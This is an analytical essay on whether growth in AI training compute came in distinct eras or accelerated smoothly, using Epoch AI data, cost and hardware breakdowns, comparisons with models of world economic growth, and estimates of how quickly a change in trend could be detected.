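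Growth in the training compute of language models may also explain the slight sign of acceleration among notable models. Many new language models joined the list well below the frontier, and their compute then grew very fast from one model to the next, which would first hold the average down and then push it up. The best-fitting kink for notable models fits this pattern. Fitting the same curves to notable models without the language models would test this explanation, but Epoch AI doesn't seem to have published such a fit.

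## Do the causes of growth favour distinct eras?

A bend in the graph is more believable as the start of an era if something else changed at about the same time. The hardware method of estimating training compute shows where to look:

training compute = chip speed × number of chips × training time × utilisation

These four factors multiply, so their growth rates, measured in orders of magnitude per year, add together. If every factor grows at a constant rate, so does compute. If the compute used in a typical training run starts growing faster, at least one factor must have started growing faster too.

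### What growth has consisted of since 2018

Epoch AI measured these growth rates for frontier models released since 2018. The ranges span the 10th to 90th percentiles of its bootstrap results.

| Factor | Growth a year | Range | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 0.15 |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 0.23 |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 0.18 |

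Multiplied together, these rates give about 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly. They differ because some data is missing, so each factor's rate comes from a different set of models. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year, which was not statistically significantly different from the direct measurement.

Utilisation grew by perhaps 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models and left utilisation out of the breakdown. The number of chips accounted for about 40% of the growth among the ten largest models and 48% among the five largest.

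Training time is the least settled factor. Epoch AI found that training time grew 1.4x a year for the five largest language models at each date since 2020. Its analysis of power use puts the growth at fourfold over ten years, or about 1.15x a year. The two figures cover different models and years.

Chip speed probably jumped at least once. It grows 1.4x a year if Epoch AI starts its fit in 2018 but 1.6x if the fit starts in 2017, so the chips used to train the 2017 models must have been well below the later trend. The move to less precise arithmetic, which Epoch AI credits with an eightfold gain in efficiency over ten years, may partly explain the jump. Developers can make each switch only once, so it raises the level of training compute without permanently changing its growth rate.

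This breakdown can't test the boundaries at 2010 or late 2015, because it starts after both. Epoch AI also fitted a single constant growth rate to each factor, so the results don't show whether the growth of any factor sped up or slowed down after 2018.

### From chips to money

Developers have to pay for more chips, so growth in their number should show up in spending. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the cost of 41 frontier models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. A developer can reuse its chips, so they counted only the value that the chips lost during the final training run:

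hardware cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and the 0.32 comes from assuming that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones appear. Including electricity, the cost of training grew 2.4x a year (90% interval 2.0x to 2.9x).

At the rates in the table, chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by training time) grew 2.6x a year, about as fast as spending.

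Buying the hardware for a training run costs far more than the run itself. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, compared with $40 million for the training run. Hardware purchase costs for frontier models grew 2.5x a year.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers grew 1.9x a year from 2019 to 2025. It attributes the difference from the 2.4x figure to longer training runs and rising staff costs, but staff costs can't contribute because the 2.4x figure covers only hardware and electricity. Longer training alone is enough to explain the difference, since 1.9x for hardware and 1.4x for training time multiply to 2.7x.

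Growth in training compute can also be divided into growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar. Spending growth of 2.4x a year is 0.38 orders of magnitude a year. Cottier and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar improved by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which brings the total to 0.52, or 3.3x a year. If frontier compute grew 4.2x a year, 0.10 remains unexplained. Lower precision might account for nearly all of that, because the 0.14 figure is for 32-bit arithmetic and an eightfold gain from lower precision over ten years would add 0.09 a year. On these figures, spending accounted for about three-fifths of the growth at the frontier.

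### A new source of growth

The best argument for separate eras is that spending on training runs grew quickly after 2010 and had not done so before.

For the later period, Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* covers 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. The cost of the final training run grew 3.1x a year, or 0.49 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that compute per dollar improved 1.35x a year, or 0.13 orders of magnitude. Together, these imply that training compute grew by 0.62 orders of magnitude a year, which is close to the growth rate of notable models. The figures agree partly because Epoch AI calculated many of the costs by dividing a system's training compute by an estimate of compute per dollar.

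Before 2010, compute per dollar seems to have grown faster than training compute, although training compute is usually said to have followed hardware because its doubling time of 21.3 months is close to that of Moore's law. Nordhaus found that compute per dollar doubled about every 22 months from 1945 to 1980 and every 13 months afterwards. If we extend the second rate to 2010, compute per dollar rose by about thirteen orders of magnitude from 1952 to 2010, while training compute rose by only about ten.

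Spending on a typical notable training run would then have fallen about a thousandfold. This figure is very rough. If training compute doubled every 17.0 months, the shortest doubling time in the 95% interval, spending would have fallen only about fourfold.

In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) described such a fall in AI research as a whole. From 1960 to 1990, funding decreased and researchers moved to cheaper computers. This cancelled out the gains from better hardware, and the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second). *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online extract, lists prices of $100,000 for a minicomputer in the early 1980s, $10,000 for a workstation later that decade, and a few thousand dollars for a personal computer in the 1990s. Once prices stopped falling in 1990, the speed available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching several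 hundred MIPS by 1998.

Spending per run probably fell or at most stayed flat before 2010, then roughly tripled every year. Hardware can't explain the acceleration, because compute per dollar has improved more slowly since 2010 than in the previous three decades. It doubled every 13 months in those decades, or grew 1.9x a year, compared with 1.35x a year recently. Epoch AI's latest figure, for chips since 2023, is still only 1.49x.

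Moravec's history also suggests a boundary in 1990, in the middle of a period that Sevilla and colleagues treat as a single era. If compute per program was flat until 1990 and then doubled every year until 2010, growth would average zero before 1981 and 0.21 orders of magnitude a year from 1981 to 2010. A difference of that size is at the limit of what can be detected with the 19 early models, so the record of training compute neither confirms nor rules out a change in 1990.

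This comparison calls for caution because MIPS measures speed, and a researcher with a slow computer can let it run for longer. Moravec also described typical machines, and a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies asked whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the fastest one available to anybody. If it depended on the median, the commentary pointed out, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest could speed up AI.

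Moravec noted one major exception, computer chess, which was prestigious enough to get much better machines. Other notable early models may also have come from unusually well-equipped groups.

### How quickly did practice change?

The changes behind the bend around 2010 took several years. Researchers were training models on GPUs by the mid-2000s, and deep learning took over speech recognition between 2009 and 2012.

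Even if every field had switched suddenly, the overall trend would have bent gradually, because the fields switched at different times. Suppose growth in each field jumped from 0.17 to 0.64 orders of magnitude a year, on dates spread evenly from 2009 to 2012. The average growth rate would then climb steadily for three years, and the resulting curve would be at most a factor of 1.5 above one with a sharp kink in the middle of that period. With dates spread from 2005 to 2012, the largest gap would be a factor of 2.6. A typical notable model lies a factor of 40 to 60 from the trend, so the compute data could hardly show how gradual the bend was.

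GPUs helped to start the fast growth in training compute, but they do little to explain why it continued. Moving to a faster kind of chip gives a one-time gain. If GPUs had made training ten times faster over a seven-year transition, they would have added 0.14 orders of magnitude a year during that period and nothing afterwards. Growth stayed fast because developers kept adding chips and training for longer.

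For most models, growth in training compute didn't require big budgets at first. One version of Epoch AI's cost trend runs from $0.02 per training run in 2009 to $80,000 in 2022. On that trend, a typical run cost less than $100 until late 2016. Researchers could have increased compute a great deal without spending more, by making fuller use of the computers they already had. The estimated costs would still have risen, because they are based on the value of the compute used. "Spending-led growth" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the early 2010s.

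The evidence on causes thus supports a real change around 2010, though it took perhaps three to seven years. A trend line that bends over several years fits this better than one that breaks in a single year. The evidence gives little support to a smooth acceleration over all seventy years, because the main cause of the later growth was absent, or worked in the opposite direction, for most of the earlier period.

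There is less evidence for the boundary in late 2015. Sevilla and colleagues thought that large corporations' bigger training budgets had broken the earlier trend. To test this, we would need comparable estimates of spending at the frontier before and after 2015. Cottier and colleagues don't provide them, because they began their dataset in October 2015 to match the proposed start of the Large-Scale Era.

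### Sums and maxima

The overall trend can also speed up when none of its parts does. Suppose two kinds of project use the same amount of compute in year 0, then one grows at a constant 1.5x a year and the other at a constant 4.5x. The table shows the growth rates of their total and of the larger of the two over the year up to each date.

| Growth in the year up to | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
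| Sum of the two | 1.6x | 1.8x | 2.3x | 3.0x | 3.8x | 4.2x |
| Larger of the two | 1.5x | 1.5x | 1.5x | 4.5x | 4.5x | 4.5x |

The sum accelerates smoothly because its growth rate is an average of the two rates, weighted by each project's share of the total. The faster project's share keeps rising, so the average moves towards its rate. If a and b are the continuous growth rates of the two projects, and p is the faster one's share, the growth rate of the sum increases at a speed of

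p × (1 − p) × (a − b)²

This is positive whenever the two rates differ, so a sum of exponentials bends upward on a logarithmic graph. The bend is sharpest when the shares are equal.

The maximum instead has a kink where one project overtakes the other. But the sum is never more than twice the maximum, a difference of 0.30 orders of magnitude, so the two would be easy to confuse in data as scattered as the record of training compute.

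Which of these applies depends on what the graph shows. The compute used in a single training run is the product of its factors, so adding exponentials can't explain why its growth speeds up. The sum describes the total compute used by many projects, and the maximum describes the largest model at each date, which can come from any field. The trend line for notable models is closer to an average of logarithms, and it can steepen if a growing share of the models comes from fast-growing fields.

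Growth in frontier training compute did not speed up when language models reached the frontier in about 2020, though this had looked likely. It would have sped up if language models' training compute had kept growing at the 9.5x a year that Epoch AI measured, but growth among the largest language models slowed to about 5x a year.

The smaller of two exponentials can explain why growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, but a sum or maximum of exponentials can't, because its growth rate never falls. Suppose the compute that developers know how to use grows 6.5x a year and the compute they can obtain grows 4.2x a year. Actual use will grow 6.5x a year until it reaches the limit of what they can obtain, then 4.2x a year.

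### What slowed the frontier?

Epoch AI suggested an explanation of this kind, which it called a compute overhang. In this account, experiments between 2010 and 2018 were small compared with the available compute. Researchers found that larger models worked better, and quickly moved to larger GPU clusters. Above roughly 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to build, so growth slowed. Epoch AI said it wasn't confident in this explanation and didn't test it.

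Growth in the number of chips used by individual projects fits the idea of distinct eras. AlexNet's developers used two GPUs in 2012. Google used 800 for NASv3 in 2016, and Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 (Rahman, *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*). The number of chips grew more than fourfold a year from 2012 to 2016 and about 1.5x a year from 2016 to 2024.

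NASv3 exaggerates the contrast because Google used it to train thousands of small networks, and that work is easier to divide among many chips than training one large model. But if we replace it with a project using 100 GPUs, the top of OpenAI's range for large projects in 2014–2016, the early growth is still 2.7x a year. Three or four projects are too few to establish a trend, but the contrast is in the direction we would expect from an overhang.

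The threshold of 10²² FLOP makes sense only as a limit on what most groups could manage with the chips and clusters of around 2018. It can't have been permanent, because about 30 chips could do that much computation in a month at the speed and utilisation that Epoch AI gives for Llama 2-70B.

Falling budgets before 2010 could have helped create an overhang. If spending per run had fallen a thousandfold, growth of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year from 2010 would have reversed the fall by about 2016. That is close to the start of the interval for the slowdown, but the thousandfold fall is far too uncertain for the match to confirm the explanation.

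Sevilla and colleagues had already suggested that dedicated clusters were difficult to build and use. A very large model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so engineers have to split it among many and keep them all supplied with data. Mistakes are also expensive. After training GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers discovered that a bug had left some test material in its training data, but they could not afford to train it again. Nobody seems to have measured how much these problems slowed the growth of training compute, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

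The evidence is better on budget caps, another suggestion in the 2022 paper. Google's T5 language model may have cost $10 million in cloud computing. OpenAI had $500 million in computing credits from Microsoft, which would have capped its training runs if it had no other money for compute. Epoch AI later estimated that the cost of large-scale systems had grown by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year since September 2015 (90% interval 0.1 to 0.4), less than half the rate for all systems.

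However, Cottier and colleagues found 0.38 for frontier models (interval 0.29 to 0.47), using the top-ten definition and including models from 2023. The two intervals overlap, and spending on the largest models may well have grown more slowly than spending on typical ones. But spending kept growing, and the $800 million of hardware behind GPT-4 is hard to reconcile with a fixed cap.

Company budgets have risen much further since then. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These figures are only indirect evidence about training runs, because they include the cost of running models for users. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final training runs account for a minority of compute spending even within research and development.

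Sevilla and colleagues pointed out that undisclosed models could make growth look slower than it was. If companies stopped publishing their largest models in about 2018, the largest known models would have used less compute than the largest ones actually trained. This is difficult to test, although OpenAI did publish GPT-3, the largest known model of 2020.

The chip shortage of 2020–2022 came too late to have started the slowdown, since Epoch AI's interval for the slowdown's date ends in August 2019. Supply problems could still have held growth back later. In Germany and Austria, GPUs sold for up to three times the recommended price in 2021, and Nvidia reportedly struggled to supply its best chips. The shortage also overlaps with the slowdown among the largest language models around mid-2020, but those models' arrival at the frontier is enough to explain that slowdown.

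## What does each description predict about the next change?

A fitted kinked line consists of two growth rates and the date when one replaced the other. If we extend it into the future, the latest rate, 4.2x a year for frontier models, continues indefinitely. To forecast the next era, we need a second model of how often breaks occur. The formula for smooth acceleration gives a growth rate for every future date without a second model.

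### Counting breaks

The simplest second model treats a break as a random event with the same chance every year, however long ago the last one was. If breaks occur r times a year on average, the chance of at least one in the next h years is

1 − e^(−rh)

We can estimate r by dividing the number of past breaks by the number of years. We count two breaks in the 74 years from 1952 to 2026, the bend around 2010 and the slowdown at the frontier around 2018. That makes r about 0.027, and the chance of another break within five years is 13%. If we start in 2010 and count only the slowdown, there was one break in 16 years, and the chance rises to 27%.

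Other counts are just as defensible. The ranges in this table come from the 95% confidence interval for r.

| What we count | Breaks | Years | Chance of another within five years | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record, 2010 only | 1 | 74 | 7% | under 1% to 31% |
| Full record, 2010 and 2018 | 2 | 74 | 13% | 2% to 39% |
| Full record, 2010, late 2015 and 2018 | 3 | 74 | 18% | 4% to 45% |
| Frontier models since 2010 | 1 | 16 | 27% | 1% to 82% |
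| Notable models since 2010 | 0 | 16 | 0% | 0% to 68% |

The ranges are so wide that the choice between 13% and 27% hardly matters. Even the zero in the last row doesn't rule out frequent breaks. If breaks came once every five years on average, there would still be a 4% chance of seeing none in sixteen years.

The 13% figure also combines breaks from two groups of models, because the 2010 bend appears among notable models in general and the 2018 slowdown only at the frontier. It treats 1952 to 2010 as 58 years without a break, although a threefold change in growth could have gone undetected among the 19 early models. Any break in the last few years may not be visible yet.

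The economist Thomas Philippon used the same kind of model for productivity, describing its growth as a series of straight lines whose slope changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. According to The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, he briefly suggested that each year brings a new break with a probability of about 0.5% to 1%, or about 2.5% to 5% over five years. The blog's author found this unsatisfying because growth has accelerated over the long term. If breaks become more common as growth speeds up, a constant r will be too low for the future. Training compute has had only two breaks, so we can't check whether this is true of it.

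A break could also speed growth up, as in 2010, or slow it down, as in 2018. The direction of a break matters more to a forecast than its probability. At 4.2x a year, frontier training compute would grow about 1,300-fold in five years. If the rate fell to 1.5x a year halfway through, compute would grow about 100-fold, and if the rate rose to 10x, about 11,000-fold.

### Growth that only speeds up

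If acceleration is smooth, growth gets faster every year until an outside factor stops it, so there is no next break whose date could be predicted. The curves in the earlier illustration, which are not fitted to the data, show how much difference this acceleration would make over five years.

| Model | Growth a year, start of 2026 | Growth a year, start of 2031 | Total growth over the five years |
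|---|---|---|---|
| Kinked line | 4.4x | 4.4x | 1,700-fold |
| Quadratic | 6.0x | 7.1x | 12,000-fold |
| Exponentially rising rate | 8.8x | 14x | 160,000-fold |

The hyperbola has no entry because it reaches infinity in 2028.

Forecasts based on an exponentially rising growth rate are easier to refute than those based on discrete eras. Steady growth of 4x a year until 2031 would be strong evidence against the rising rate, but discrete eras are compatible with steady growth, a speed-up or a slowdown.

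Faster growth also reaches any fixed limit sooner. Suppose no developer can train a model with more than 10²⁹ FLOP, 200 times the estimate for Grok 4. Starting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the kinked line reaches that limit in early 2029, and the curve with an exponentially rising rate reaches it in late 2027. Growth would have to slow at the limit under either description, so a future slowdown would not by itself favour discrete eras over continuous acceleration.

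### The same dispute about world output

Researchers have had a very similar argument about the growth of the world economy. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of world output as a few periods of exponential growth and uses them to estimate when the next one will begin. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) models world output since 10,000 BCE as hyperbolic growth with random shocks.

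Hanson's preferred model, in a version revised in 2000, combines an old mode of growth, x, with a new one, y:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The constant a determines how sudden the transition is. If a is 1, output is the sum of the two modes. As a increases, output approaches the larger of the two and the transition becomes a sharp kink. A value close to zero spreads the transition over a long time. The kinked line for training compute has no such gradual transition.

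| Mode | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Doublings of output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | about 150x |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | about 250x |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | about 140x |

The speed-up for hunting is relative to the growth of animal brains, which Hanson used as a stand-in for an earlier mode. The value of *a* is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which was fairly sharp, and 0.094 for the change to industry, which was very gradual.

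Hanson forecast the next growth mode by assuming that its speed-up, and the amount of growth before it, would resemble past ones. The past speed-ups are similar, so they imply a narrow range for the new doubling time, 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The predicted start dates vary much more. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996, before Hanson wrote the paper. A different way of counting the doublings gives 2067 and 2075. In a later revision, Hanson put the new doubling time in days and said the pattern only weakly suggested such a change.

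Hanson also refitted the model to data up to 1900. The refitted model gave almost the right doubling time for the industrial mode, 6.4 years instead of 6.3, but it put the transition at about 2060 instead of 2020. As a result, it predicted a 22-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, when the actual rise was 37-fold.

Hanson's fitted values imply that world output should have doubled about every 13 years between 2000 and 2019. According to Roodman, it took all 19 years to double once.

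Roodman's main objection to Hanson's model is that it has little theory behind it. Roodman said in an online discussion that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that the seeds of every economic revolution, past and future, were there from the start. Each mode would have to have been growing unseen at its own rate for two million years. Hanson suggested that a new mode may need an economy of a certain size before it can begin, but the fitted formula doesn't include such a threshold.

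Roodman's alternative has no modes. In simplified form, it is

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

where y is world output, and s, B and δ are constants. If B is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on the size of the economy, and output grows exponentially. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, because more people have more ideas and everyone can use them. Without the shocks and δ, this is the hyperbola from earlier, with n = 1/B.

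Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the first term by about 46%. Because the model includes shocks, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries, it gives a range of dates for infinite output. The median is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, had found a similar date, 2052 ± 10, from population, output and financial indices.

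Roodman did not expect infinite output, but he took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could speed up greatly or collapse. He also argued that standard growth theory explains acceleration more easily than constant growth, which its models produce only if economists assume it.

The main objection is that since 1960, output has fallen further and further below what Roodman's model predicts. The model's median date for infinite output has also moved later. It was 2031 using data up to 2000, and adding nineteen more years of data moved it to 2047.

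Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Roodman worked, gives a reason why economic growth stopped accelerating. Before about 1880, more output led to more people, who had more ideas and produced more output. After that, people had fewer children as they became richer, which broke the loop, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. An earlier hyperbola, which von Foerster and colleagues fitted to world population in 1960, reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1% a year.

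The dispute is also partly about what counts as hyperbolic. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examined the claim that the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, which means a B of 1. Roodman replied in the comments on the paper that this test was too narrow, since any B above zero leads to infinity. Similarly, if one accelerating curve doesn't fit the growth of training compute, others may still fit.

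The shape of modern economic growth is still unsettled, even with more data. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence in *Is Growth Additive?* that productivity rises by a steady amount rather than a steady percentage. If so, its percentage growth rate declines over time, which fits neither Hanson's modes nor Roodman's hyperbola.

### Applying the two methods to training compute

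We can try Hanson's method on training compute. In the first era, from 1952 to 2010, compute grew by about ten orders of magnitude. At 0.64 orders of magnitude a year, the second era would match that growth in 15 or 16 years and end in 2025 or 2026. If growth then sped up by the same factor as in 2010, compute would double every month and a half, or grow almost 300x a year.

This forecast is based on one completed era and one speed-up, whereas Hanson had two or three of each and still could not date the next transition well. The method also assumes that every new mode is faster than the last, which is already false for the frontier, where growth slowed in 2018.

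Roodman's method depends on a feedback loop, and training compute may have one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes how investment pays for larger machines, which produce more capable AI systems, which attract more users and more investment. If this loop were strong enough, growth should have sped up as models became larger. But growth at the frontier slowed after 2018, even as training compute reached new highs. The loop may exist but be too weak to outweigh other causes, or it may have started too recently to affect the trend.

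The two descriptions differ less over long periods than in their forecasts for the next five years. Roodman pointed out that if Hanson's modes kept arriving in ever faster succession, they too would lead to infinite growth. Over a long enough period, a series of upward breaks at ever shorter intervals looks like smooth acceleration. Seventy years of training compute, with one clear upward break, is too short a record to show this pattern.

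### How earlier extrapolations turned out

OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months is the clearest case of a trend that did not last. In 2022, Lohn and Musser extended it to show where it would lead. They priced training on Google's chips at about $450 per petaflop/s-day and compared the cost of the largest model with famous projects:

| Cost of one training run on OpenAI's trend | Date reached |
|---|---|
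| National Ignition Facility, $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson, $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme at its share of the US economy, about $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US gross domestic product | June 2026 |

Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser also estimated that by December 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If there were ten times as many chips as they assumed, that date would be a year later.

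It is easier to predict when a very fast trend must end than when a slower one must, because an error in the estimated limit on compute moves the date less. At 3.4 months per doubling, compute grows about 11.5x a year, so a tenfold error in the limit moves the date by eleven months. At 4.2x a year, the same error moves it by nineteen months.

Lohn and Musser used these costs to argue that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already, and they were right. Their trend line reached just over a million petaflop/s-days, or almost 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the end of 2021. The largest model on Epoch AI's list was still below that at the start of 2025. By July 2025, the trend line would have reached about a thousand times the training compute of Grok 4.

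But the trend broke long before it reached any of those limits. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the trend implied a model about five times larger, costing $9.4 million, which companies could have paid. Such limits therefore give only the latest possible date for a break, and the trend may break years earlier for more ordinary reasons.

Lohn and Musser were less successful at predicting what came next. They expected AI research to turn partly away from using ever more compute, though they said growth would probably slow rather than stop. Frontier compute kept growing at about 4x a year.

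In the same year, Epoch AI made a forecast that explicitly modelled when the fast era would end. It considered how quickly computing might get cheaper and how long spending could outgrow the economy. In its three scenarios, doubling every six months could continue for another 8, 12 or 18 years, with weights of 75%, 20% and 5%. The weighted average is a little over nine years, which puts the end of the era around 2031. In each simulation, growth slowed gradually, rather than abruptly, back towards a doubling time of about 20 months.

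The median projection for the largest model in 2025 was 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 95% interval of about 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. The largest model on the current list at the start of that year had used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well within the interval, but Grok 4, in July, used more than three times the upper bound. The median for 2030 is 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Training compute would reach that level from Grok 4 by growing less than 3x a year, so the median implies a substantial slowdown. Growth of 4.2x a year from Grok 4 would put the largest model near the upper end of the 2030 interval.

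Epoch AI later tested a constant growth rate of 4x to 5x a year on the largest models of 2023. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020:

| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | At 4x a year | At 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |

The match is close, but Epoch AI made the calculation in 2024, after both models had come out, and chose the growth rate from data that included them. Using only data from before GPT-3, it would have found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Those rates give between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Gemini Ultra, a fifteenfold range. The actual estimate falls within that range, but the range is wide enough to include many other outcomes.

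Grok 4 allows a fairer test, because it came out more than a year after Epoch AI recommended the 4x to 5x rate for forecasting. Starting from Gemini Ultra, that rate gives 4.5 × 10²⁶ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, and the estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶. This is only one success, and it depends on the date, because at the start of 2025 the record was still at Gemini Ultra's level and the forecast would have been at least four times too high.

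### Limits as a forecast

The number of past breaks in the trend can't show whether growth will speed up or slow down at the next one, but the causes of breaks may. Developers train the largest models on AI supercomputers, so limits on these machines also limit training compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the ten leading machines grew 2.5x a year from 2019 to 2025 (90% interval 2.4x to 2.7x). The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6x a year. The leading machine in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and drew about 300 megawatts.

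Training compute grew faster than this partly because companies built up computing power faster than governments and universities did. The performance of company machines, measured at their fastest numerical precision, grew 3.0x a year, and training runs became 1.4x longer each year. Multiplied together, these rates give 4.2x a year, the growth rate of frontier training compute since 2018.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* extended these trends to June 2030 and compared the results with what seemed achievable:

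| Limit | Where the trend leads by 2030 | What the estimate implies |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 16 months for one run | Longer than the estimated optimum, so growth should stop by about 2030 |
| Power | 9 gigawatts for one machine | 2 gigawatts in 2028 is likely feasible, 9 in 2030 would be very difficult |
| Chips | 2 million in one machine | 1% to 27% of a year's production, so probably no limit before 2030 |
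| Spending | $200 billion for hardware, plus about $90 billion for the data centre | Compatible with plans announced by 2025 |

Training runs are only worth lengthening up to a point, because a developer who waits can start later with better chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow 3.0x a year instead of 4.2x, a break about as large as the one in 2018. It is uncertain when this would happen because estimates of past growth in training time differ. If training time grows 1.15x a year instead of 1.4x, the longest runs in 2030 would last only about six months, still far from the limit.

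Power is the most likely of the four to cause a break, according to the same study. In early 2025, no known data-centre campus used more than a gigawatt, and 9 gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors. A developer would need permits, equipment and often the local community's consent. If the power supply were fixed, a machine's performance would still grow about 1.3x a year because chips become more efficient. With longer training runs as well, training compute could grow 1.9x a year, less than half the current rate but faster than the 1.5x a year before 2010.

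The power limit applies to a single site, though, and developers can divide a training run among several. Google and OpenAI reportedly did so for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5. This would loosen the limit around 2029 but not remove it, because the sites have to exchange data over long distances and the total supply of power still has to grow.

From 2019 to 2025, the largest company supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. If companies stopped building larger machines, training runs could keep growing for almost two years by using more of the existing ones. However, companies also need the other nine-tenths of that computing power for experiments and to run models for their users.

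The estimates for chips and spending are less precise. The range for chips, 1% to 27%, reflects uncertainty about current production and the choice to assume growth of 1.3x or 2x a year. The spending trend implies that the leading machine of June 2026 would contain about $14 billion of hardware. Microsoft alone announced plans in 2025 to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Spending therefore doesn't seem to have been the tightest limit so far, although investors will pay for a $200 billion machine only if AI earns enough to justify it.

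All four limits would slow growth. Developers would not all reach them at once, so the frontier might slow down over several years, as in Epoch AI's 2022 simulations, without a clear breakpoint.

Growth could still shift to a faster rate, but not for long. For training compute to grow 10x a year, with chips and training times improving as before, the hardware cost of the leading machine would have to grow by more than 5x a year. Starting from Colossus's $7 billion, that cost would reach $200 billion in about two years instead of five.

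## How soon could a new era be recognised?

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable models grew 1.5x to 11.8x a year (90% interval) from February 2022 to May 2024. Those 27 months of data were therefore not enough to tell the slow growth of the decades before 2010 from growth of more than a hundredfold every two years. We can use the width of this interval to estimate how long a new growth rate would have to last before anyone could recognise it.

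### How the uncertainty shrinks

Suppose that n models appear each year, evenly spaced, and that each lies above or below the trend by a typical distance of s orders of magnitude. If we fit a line to T years of these models, the standard error of its slope is

s × √(12 ÷ (n × T³))

The error in the fitted slope is proportional to T^(-3/2), where T is the length of the record, so doubling the record cuts the error by a factor of 2.8. A factor of √T comes from averaging over more models. The other factor of T comes from the longer period they cover, because an error of a given size tilts a long line less than a short one.

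On a logarithmic scale, Epoch AI's interval has a margin of 0.45 orders of magnitude a year either way, for a record of 2.25 years. For other lengths,

margin of error ≈ 0.45 × (2.25 ÷ T)^1.5

Growth rates of 4.4x and 2.2x a year differ by 0.30 orders of magnitude a year. The margin of error in the estimated growth rate shrinks to that size after 2.9 years. Estimating the rate to within 25% requires a margin of about 0.10, which takes a little over six years.

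Even 2.9 years after growth falls from 4.4x to 2.2x, there is only a 50% chance of ruling out the old rate. Half of all estimates will be above 2.2x, and their intervals will still include 4.4x. For an 80% chance, the margin of error must be about two-thirds of the gap between the two rates. The table gives the delays in years from the change.

| Yearly growth factor falls to | Notable models, 50% chance | Notable models, 80% chance | Frontier models, 50% chance | Frontier models, 80% chance |
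|---|---|---|---|---|
| a third of the old one | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| half | 2.9 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| three-quarters | 5.3 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 5.5 |

A speed-up would take as long to detect as an equally large slowdown, so a doubling from 4.4x to 8.8x has the same delays as a halving.

The frontier columns use Epoch AI's interval of 3.6x to 4.9x for growth from January 2018 to May 2024. Frontier models typically lie 0.7 orders of magnitude from their trend, compared with 1.8 for notable models, and this smaller scatter alone would nearly halve the delays. But only about seven frontier models appear each year, compared with nearly fifty notable ones in the 2022–2024 window, which removes most of the advantage. Estimating the frontier growth rate to within 25% would still take about five years.

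These calculations assume that models keep appearing at the same pace, that the scatter stays constant and that errors are independent. They also assume that we know the old growth rate exactly and the date it changed. Most departures from these assumptions lengthen the delay. For example, if correlated errors halved the independent information, each delay would increase by about a quarter. Having to search for the date of the break would lengthen the delays further.

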